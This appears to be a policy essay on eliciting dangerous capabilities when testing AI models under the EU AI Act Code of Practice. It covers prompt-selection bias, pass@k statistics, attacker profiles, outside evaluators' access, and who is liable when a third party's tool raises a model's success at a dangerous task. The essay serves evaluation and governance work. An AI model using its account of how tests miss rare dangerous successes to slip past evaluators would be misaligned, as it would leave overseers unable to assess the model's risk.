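Evaluators also have to separate the tasks they use to improve the system from those they use to measure it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 30%. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 42% on average, by chance. On new tasks, it would average 30%. Evaluators who want to avoid underestimating a model have a strong incentive to keep trying prompts, which makes this mistake easy to make.

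The institute also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker. Some attackers know a subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, while others mainly have computing power, so a chemist with a laptop and a programmer with a large budget might get different things out of the same model. Reporting a separate result for each kind of attacker would be more useful than giving one score for an unspecified "attacker", and would make it easier to check whether a developer had met the Code's standard of matching likely misusers.

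The protocol would best separate latent from added capabilities if each test differed from the baseline in only one way. An evaluator who adds a browser, a new prompt and 50 more attempts at once learns what the combination can do, but not which change mattered. Running the same prompt for the same number of attempts with a blank tool in place of the browser would isolate the browser's contribution.

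### What the published tests leave out

Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which the Code defines as work at the forefront of the field that goes beyond best practice. Outsiders can judge whether a developer has met that standard only if the developer publishes what it did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies, three of them Chinese, with the appendix's requirements. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results for some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

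Publishing the number of attempts lets readers work out what a failure means. If a model fails a question five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. A model that completes a step 3% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts only 14% of the time. Averaging over many questions gives a much better estimate of the overall rate, but testers could still miss a rare success on one critical step.

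Outside evaluators don't always know whether they have the best setup either. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it did. The Code would help if developers followed it fully, since it entitles outside evaluators to adequate information, including past test results where appropriate. But developers can show that their tests are reproducible by sending their methods privately to the EU's AI Office, so the public may still see only a score.

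A review of a company's compliance doesn't necessarily test its reasoning. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get a separate external review of its reasoning if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In other cases, Anthropic is still working towards such reviews.

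### When a third party adds the decisive tool

Suppose a software company connects a developer's model to the tool for step three and sells the combination, which raises the success rate of the dangerous task from 0.5% to 48%. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider of an AI system, and the developer is still the provider of the model. The software company used no training compute, so the one-third criterion doesn't transfer any of the developer's duties to it, despite the higher success rate.

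The developer therefore remains responsible for assessing the model's systemic risk, within the limits of what it knew or could reasonably foresee. If it knew that customers were connecting similar tools to similar models, it should have tested that combination. If the tool was new and nobody had mentioned it, the developer may have followed every rule and still missed the danger. The software company also has duties, but those covering AI systems depend mostly on the system's intended use. A product sold for ordinary laboratory work might fall outside the strictest duties even if it can complete the dangerous task.

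Developers who sign the Code recognise the importance of cooperating with companies that modify their models or build on them, and accept that this may involve agreements to share information. This commitment is much weaker than requiring a company to notify the developer before connecting a high-risk tool.

Neither company could easily run the right test alone. The software company knows its tool but probably has no version of the model that answers dangerous requests, and no safe set of dangerous tasks to try. The developer has both but may never have heard of the tool. A contract could solve this by requiring the software company to declare certain kinds of tool in advance and the developer to test the combination before approving it. The developer could enforce the contract by cutting off the software company's access to the model.

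When a model's weights are open, the developer cannot cut off access, and the software company may never have had contact with the developer. More of the responsibility then has to fall on whoever connects the tool and whoever supplies it. For instance, a laboratory that accepts orders over the internet can check what a customer is asking it to make, whichever model wrote the order.
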